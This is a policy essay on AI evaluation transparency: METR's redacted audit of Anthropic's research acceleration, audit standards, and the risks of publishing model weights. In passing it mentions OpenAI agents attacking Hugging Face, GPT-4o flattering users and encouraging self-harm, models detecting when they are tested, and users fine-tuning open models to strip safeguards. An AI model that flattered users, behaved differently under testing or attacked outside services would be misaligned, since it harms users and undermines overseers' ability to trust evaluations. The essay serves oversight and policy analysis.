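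*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

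Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

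METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The comparison below draws on Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's accounts of the whole report.

| METR could publish | METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|
| Its overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Key intermediate measures |
| An analysis of test scores, including some for unreleased models | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
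| Its rough guess that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration | Details of what might slow further progress |
| Remarks from interviews and informal staff polls | Details of forecasts |

METR's main analysis found that published test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well. A reader who has only the scores therefore can't rule out that the pace barely changed.

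After seeing all the evidence, most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Those two figures are near the ends of the range that the public data allow, so the hidden evidence may not have narrowed the estimate much. It probably matters more for judging what caused the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't see those interpretations, so they have to trust that METR chose well among them.

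Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, he defended them by saying the missing details had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up their research.

This reason is more convincing for some items than for others. A rival that knew what slows Anthropic's research could use that to decide where to spend its money. An overall estimate of algorithmic progress would mostly reveal how fast Anthropic is moving, which METR's headline figure already shows. Anthropic also published a loss curve a month later, so it evidently considers some internal measures safe to release. The public can't tell whether that curve was part of the redacted material.

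Anthropic may have made the redactions partly for safety. If AI is advancing dangerously fast, helping every other developer speed up would harm everyone. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and the company alone decided what to remove.

Some of METR's most useful disclosures were about how the audit was conducted. METR reported that Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check would have covered how Anthropic divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work. None of this would help a competitor train a model, but it helps readers decide how far to trust the result.

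### Comparing the public and private risk reports

Private access also let METR check whether Anthropic's public statements gave a fair picture. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026, and METR also read a private version. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the factor could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

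Anthropic's public statement that the figure was less than two was accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but readers couldn't tell whether it was close to two or much lower, such as 1.2. Only someone with both versions could find the problem, and METR was able to publish the missing number even though Anthropic had redaction rights. This is better evidence for confidential access than the acceleration estimate is, because readers who know the figure can judge the wording for themselves.

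The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier risk report and found the evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence supported it. Evidently, an evaluator can work closely with a company and still contradict it in public.

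### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whose terms Goyal and colleagues described, gave the evaluators much less room.

| | Assessment of Anthropic | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Three researchers for six days |
| Scope | METR controlled its methods; Anthropic could refuse requests and dropped one planned check | Seven questions agreed in advance |
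| Access to models | None to unreleased models, and METR asked for none | No queries to the main model involved |
| What METR published | Its conclusions, without most of the key evidence | A detailed report with a description of its methods, but no prompts or code |

The Anthropic work took roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 for OpenAI. Yet Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thinks a careful reader can interpret the OpenAI report about as well as she can, which is not true of the Anthropic report. Cotra is judging her own employer's work, but her comparison illustrates that an evaluator with more access can publish a smaller share of what it sees. Readers therefore can't infer from a developer's claim of "deep access" how much the evaluator may publish.

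### Who decides what evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before publishing an account of its own security incidents, METR showed the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes after their comments. This is ordinary courtesy towards companies whose secrets METR holds, but a less independent evaluator could easily go further and soften a finding.

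A standard can strengthen an evaluator's position before negotiations start. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator checking how a company divides its computing power could cite this condition to demand the relevant records. A standard also saves both sides from negotiating every term from scratch.

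However, Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a company and an evaluator can still disagree about what is "sufficient". The access condition alone also would not have helped readers of METR's Anthropic report, because METR had seen the evidence and lacked only permission to publish it. Evaluators also need an agreement on publication, which they should settle before they get access, while they can still decline the evaluation.

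It would help if audit agreements gave auditors the right to judge the company's redactions. In March 2026 METR read the unredacted version of another Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the redactions as well as the argument. This gives readers a second opinion on whether the company removed too much, though the company still decides what to redact.

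### Whether the evidence itself should be public

In accounting, an auditor normally inspects a company's books in confidence and signs a public opinion, and investors rarely ask to see the records behind it. AI developers could similarly let evaluators inspect everything and publish only whether the risk is acceptable. This would protect secrets far better than publishing the evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. It argued that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would instead share evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. METR's report, published three weeks later, lacked most of the best evidence.

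Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early for evaluators to issue verdicts on AI risk. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Evaluators should therefore produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would no longer have to trust their judgement calls.

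Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to repeat it. They find it difficult, socially and legally, to share such details in private.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from going faster.
- Other experts could tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

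The comparison with accounting fails for the reason she gives. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, so two auditors who see the same books should reach similar opinions. Some AI audits work the same way. If an auditor uses an agreed method to measure the difference between a bank's approval rates for two groups, the public can rely on the figure without seeing the loan files. But two evaluators could read the same interviews and training records and disagree about whether AI research is accelerating dangerously, and a verdict alone would hide that disagreement.

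Defenders of confidentiality can answer that the first benefit Cotra sees in public evidence is also a drawback. She wants companies to learn enough from published details to repeat one another's work, and Anthropic redacts details to prevent rivals from doing that. The two aims are compatible when the details concern only safety, such as how a company tests whether its monitoring catches a misbehaving agent, but they conflict when the same fact matters for both risk and competition. For example, a measure of how much a new training method speeds up research is evidence of danger, but rivals could also learn from it that the method is worth copying.

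Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible and that evaluators will have to work with redactions of intellectual property, so the practical disagreement is about who has to justify each omission. Evidence about risk should be published by default, since there is no standard method yet for checking a verdict. A developer that wants to remove something should have to explain how a rival or an attacker would use it. By that test, Anthropic could probably withhold the details of a training method, but it would struggle to justify withholding a figure like 1.97.

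Some evidence would still have to stay secret, but someone other than the first evaluator could review it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. Legislators could act on what they learned, but few could interpret the training data without help, and sharing it with more readers increases the risk of a leak. A second team of evaluators could interpret the data more easily, but it too would currently need Anthropic's permission to see it.

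## Publishing code and weights

Anyone can study a model without the developer's permission once its weights are public. But "publishing a model" can mean releasing its code, weights or training data, and outsiders can do different things with each.

| What the developer publishes | What a stranger can do | What she still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read the hand-written rules, see which signals the system uses, train a model of her own if she has data | Find out what the real model would decide |
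| Weights, with the basic software to run them | Run, examine and retrain the model | Trace a fault to the records that caused it |
| Training data | Look for biased or private material, check whether test questions were in it | Run the model, unless she can afford to train one |

A model with public weights is called open-weight, even if its developer releases nothing else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some research requires more than the weights. For example, a researcher has to compare a model with its training data to learn whether the model amplifies a bias or merely repeats it.

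The code for the bank's additive score only adds up a few numbers. The training data are customers' loan histories, so the bank could not publish them without exposing its customers. Publishing the weights would make the score easier to game and copy, but a loan score can't be used as a weapon. Most fears about public weights concern general-purpose models.

### X's recommendation code

On 31 March 2023, Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its users. According to Fortune (2023), Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, wanted volunteers to improve the code and said that people who suspected Twitter of secretly hiding certain accounts would learn the truth.

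The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter's models learn how to rank posts from users' past behaviour. Releasing those models or their data would have violated users' privacy, so outsiders who had the code still could not run the system to see why it had promoted or buried a post. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared that people would game them. Those models matter most to people who suspect that Twitter is hiding their posts.

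Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was a formula, which Twitter had to publish separately because it wasn't in the code:

score = sum of (chance that the user takes an action × points for that action)

In X's algorithm, a reply that the original author answered was worth 75 retweets, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Suppose a retweet is worth one point, and the model predicts a 2 percent chance that a user will retweet a post and a 0.4 percent chance that she will reply and get an answer. The predicted retweet adds 0.02 to the post's score, and the predicted answered reply adds 0.30. An author can therefore learn from the formula alone, without seeing any code, that answering comments raises a post's score.

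Readers of the code did learn things they might not otherwise have known. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, although its public description mentioned a boost only for their replies. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that the code also contained labels for Democrats, Republicans and tweets by Musk.

In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system, in which a language model predicts what each user will like. This time it withheld the points "for security reasons", along with the trained model and its data. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. In May X (2026) added software that runs the whole process, but what people can learn from it depends on the model they load.

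Posters tried to exploit the January release to reach more people. One thread of advice on how to do so got more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said readers should be careful, because nobody could draw the thread's conclusions from the published code.

No published study seems to have measured whether posters or spammers changed their behaviour after either release. Simply comparing behaviour before and after the 2023 release would be unreliable, because automated activity also rose after Musk bought the company. Twitter made better studies harder by restricting researchers' access to its data, as *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) notes. The fear of gaming therefore remains untested here, and X's decision to withhold the points is not based on any public evidence.

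### What a developer gives up with the weights

A developer can't take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not delete anybody's copy.

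The developer also can't see how people use the model. Companies that host open models for customers may agree to watch for misuse, but nobody monitors a person who runs a copy at home.

Finally, users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Filters that run alongside a model offer even less protection, because users can switch them off. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and conclude that developers can only hope to make such changes require substantial resources. Attackers can also develop attacks on a public model and then use them against other models.

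Customers value some of the same properties. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer cannot later withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the French company Mistral pitched its latest model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

### Comparing a release with what people could already do

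A release that can't be reversed may still do little harm if people already have other ways to do the same damage. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, which is the harm that open models add to what people could do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
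3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for cyberattacks, because attackers already had automated tools for finding holes in software, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the holes first. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images made of others without consent, where there was already clear evidence of harm. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, but open image models made this much easier for non-experts, users could get around the safeguards that closed developers enforce, and many of the models could run on a laptop. A new tool can therefore add risk even when an older one could do the same harm, because it can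 enable many more people to do it.

Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had left at least one step incomplete. Those six might still be right, but they had not shown that open models increased the risk. The software judgement dates from early 2024, and someone should repeat it for today's much more capable models.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict the weights of those available at the time (NTIA, 2024). That was reasonable advice for those models, but it is little help in deciding whether to release a much stronger one.

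### Testing the worst version

Developers used to estimate the danger of an open-weight model by counting how often it refused harmful requests, but this is a poor measure of what the model could do after retraining. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore trained private copies to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and cyberattacks. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could push the model past the company's "High" danger threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

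Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. They found:

| Compared with | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the threshold | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's own tests; about equal on outside tests | Worse |
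| Other open-weight models | Generally the best, but usually by a small margin | Not tested |

OpenAI concluded that the release added little risk. The comparison with other open models probably overstated the added risk, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. The test was still far more informative than a refusal rate.

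They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and five developers in turn each release one that scores 3 points more than the last. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but the public now has a model that scores 55. A developer should therefore also set a limit on total risk and refuse to release a model that exceeds it, even if that model adds little to what is already public.

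### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could make retraining harder by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. The researchers used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the training documents. In another, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

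The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, while a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. For safety, the researchers measured knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many for an attacker who already has the equipment. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle, since even their harmless research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for habits such as writing abuse, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

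OpenAI had less encouraging results when it roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology as a comparable one trained without that cut. The most likely explanation is that the model could still learn enough from the remaining half, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of the material.

More recent work suggests that developers can do more than filter training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical texts and also trained a model against learning medicine. Restoring its medical knowledge took over 20 times as much text as it did for a model trained with filtering alone. But their model had one billion weights, and the leading open models now have about a thousand times as many.

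### Open-weight models in late 2026

Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion of them, in late October 2026. Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion, on 1 December. Amazon (2026) published these scores, in which higher is better:

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Large 4 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a software test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
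| Tasks from Amazon's own businesses | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Open models have caught up on one test and remain far behind on another, so a single figure for the gap can mislead. The marginal risk of the next release depends on which abilities it improves. An open model that matched GPT-6 Astra at science would add much more risk than one that matched it on DeepSWE.

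*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most tests of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

Mistral did release Large 4 in stages. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a plan to offer the model through an API for about three weeks, while developers, security experts and government authorities tested it, before publishing the weights. This order is sensible because Mistral could still repair or withdraw the model during those weeks. But the testing period is shorter than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for even the lowest level of outside evaluation, and Mistral had announced the publication date before testing began.

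### Could structured access replace public weights?

Many studies of what happens inside models are possible only because developers published the weights. Researchers trained lie detectors on the internal layers of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models without having to ask four companies for access. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others can investigate how a model that never learned something differs internally from one trained to suppress it. Casper and colleagues write that DeepSeek's release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available at the time.

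*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) considers other ways to achieve the aims of open release, including structured access. Structured access could support much of the same work. The developer could exclude people who misused the model, and researchers would not need computers that can run a trillion weights.

Defenders of open weights can reply that the developer would then decide who may study its product and which experiments they may run, and might turn critics away. Researchers with their own copy of the weights avoid this problem and two others that Kapoor and colleagues note: closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents others from repeating earlier experiments, and built-in safeguards can obstruct legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusive behavior.

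Public weights are the better choice for models that add little to existing dangers, because research on them needs nobody's approval and others can repeat it years later. The case for structured access is stronger for a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, since the harm from one release could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of research. Findings from weaker open models may not hold for such a model, so researchers would still need to study it directly. Its developer should therefore let an independent body decide who gets access, and keep old versions available for as long as researchers need to check one another's results.
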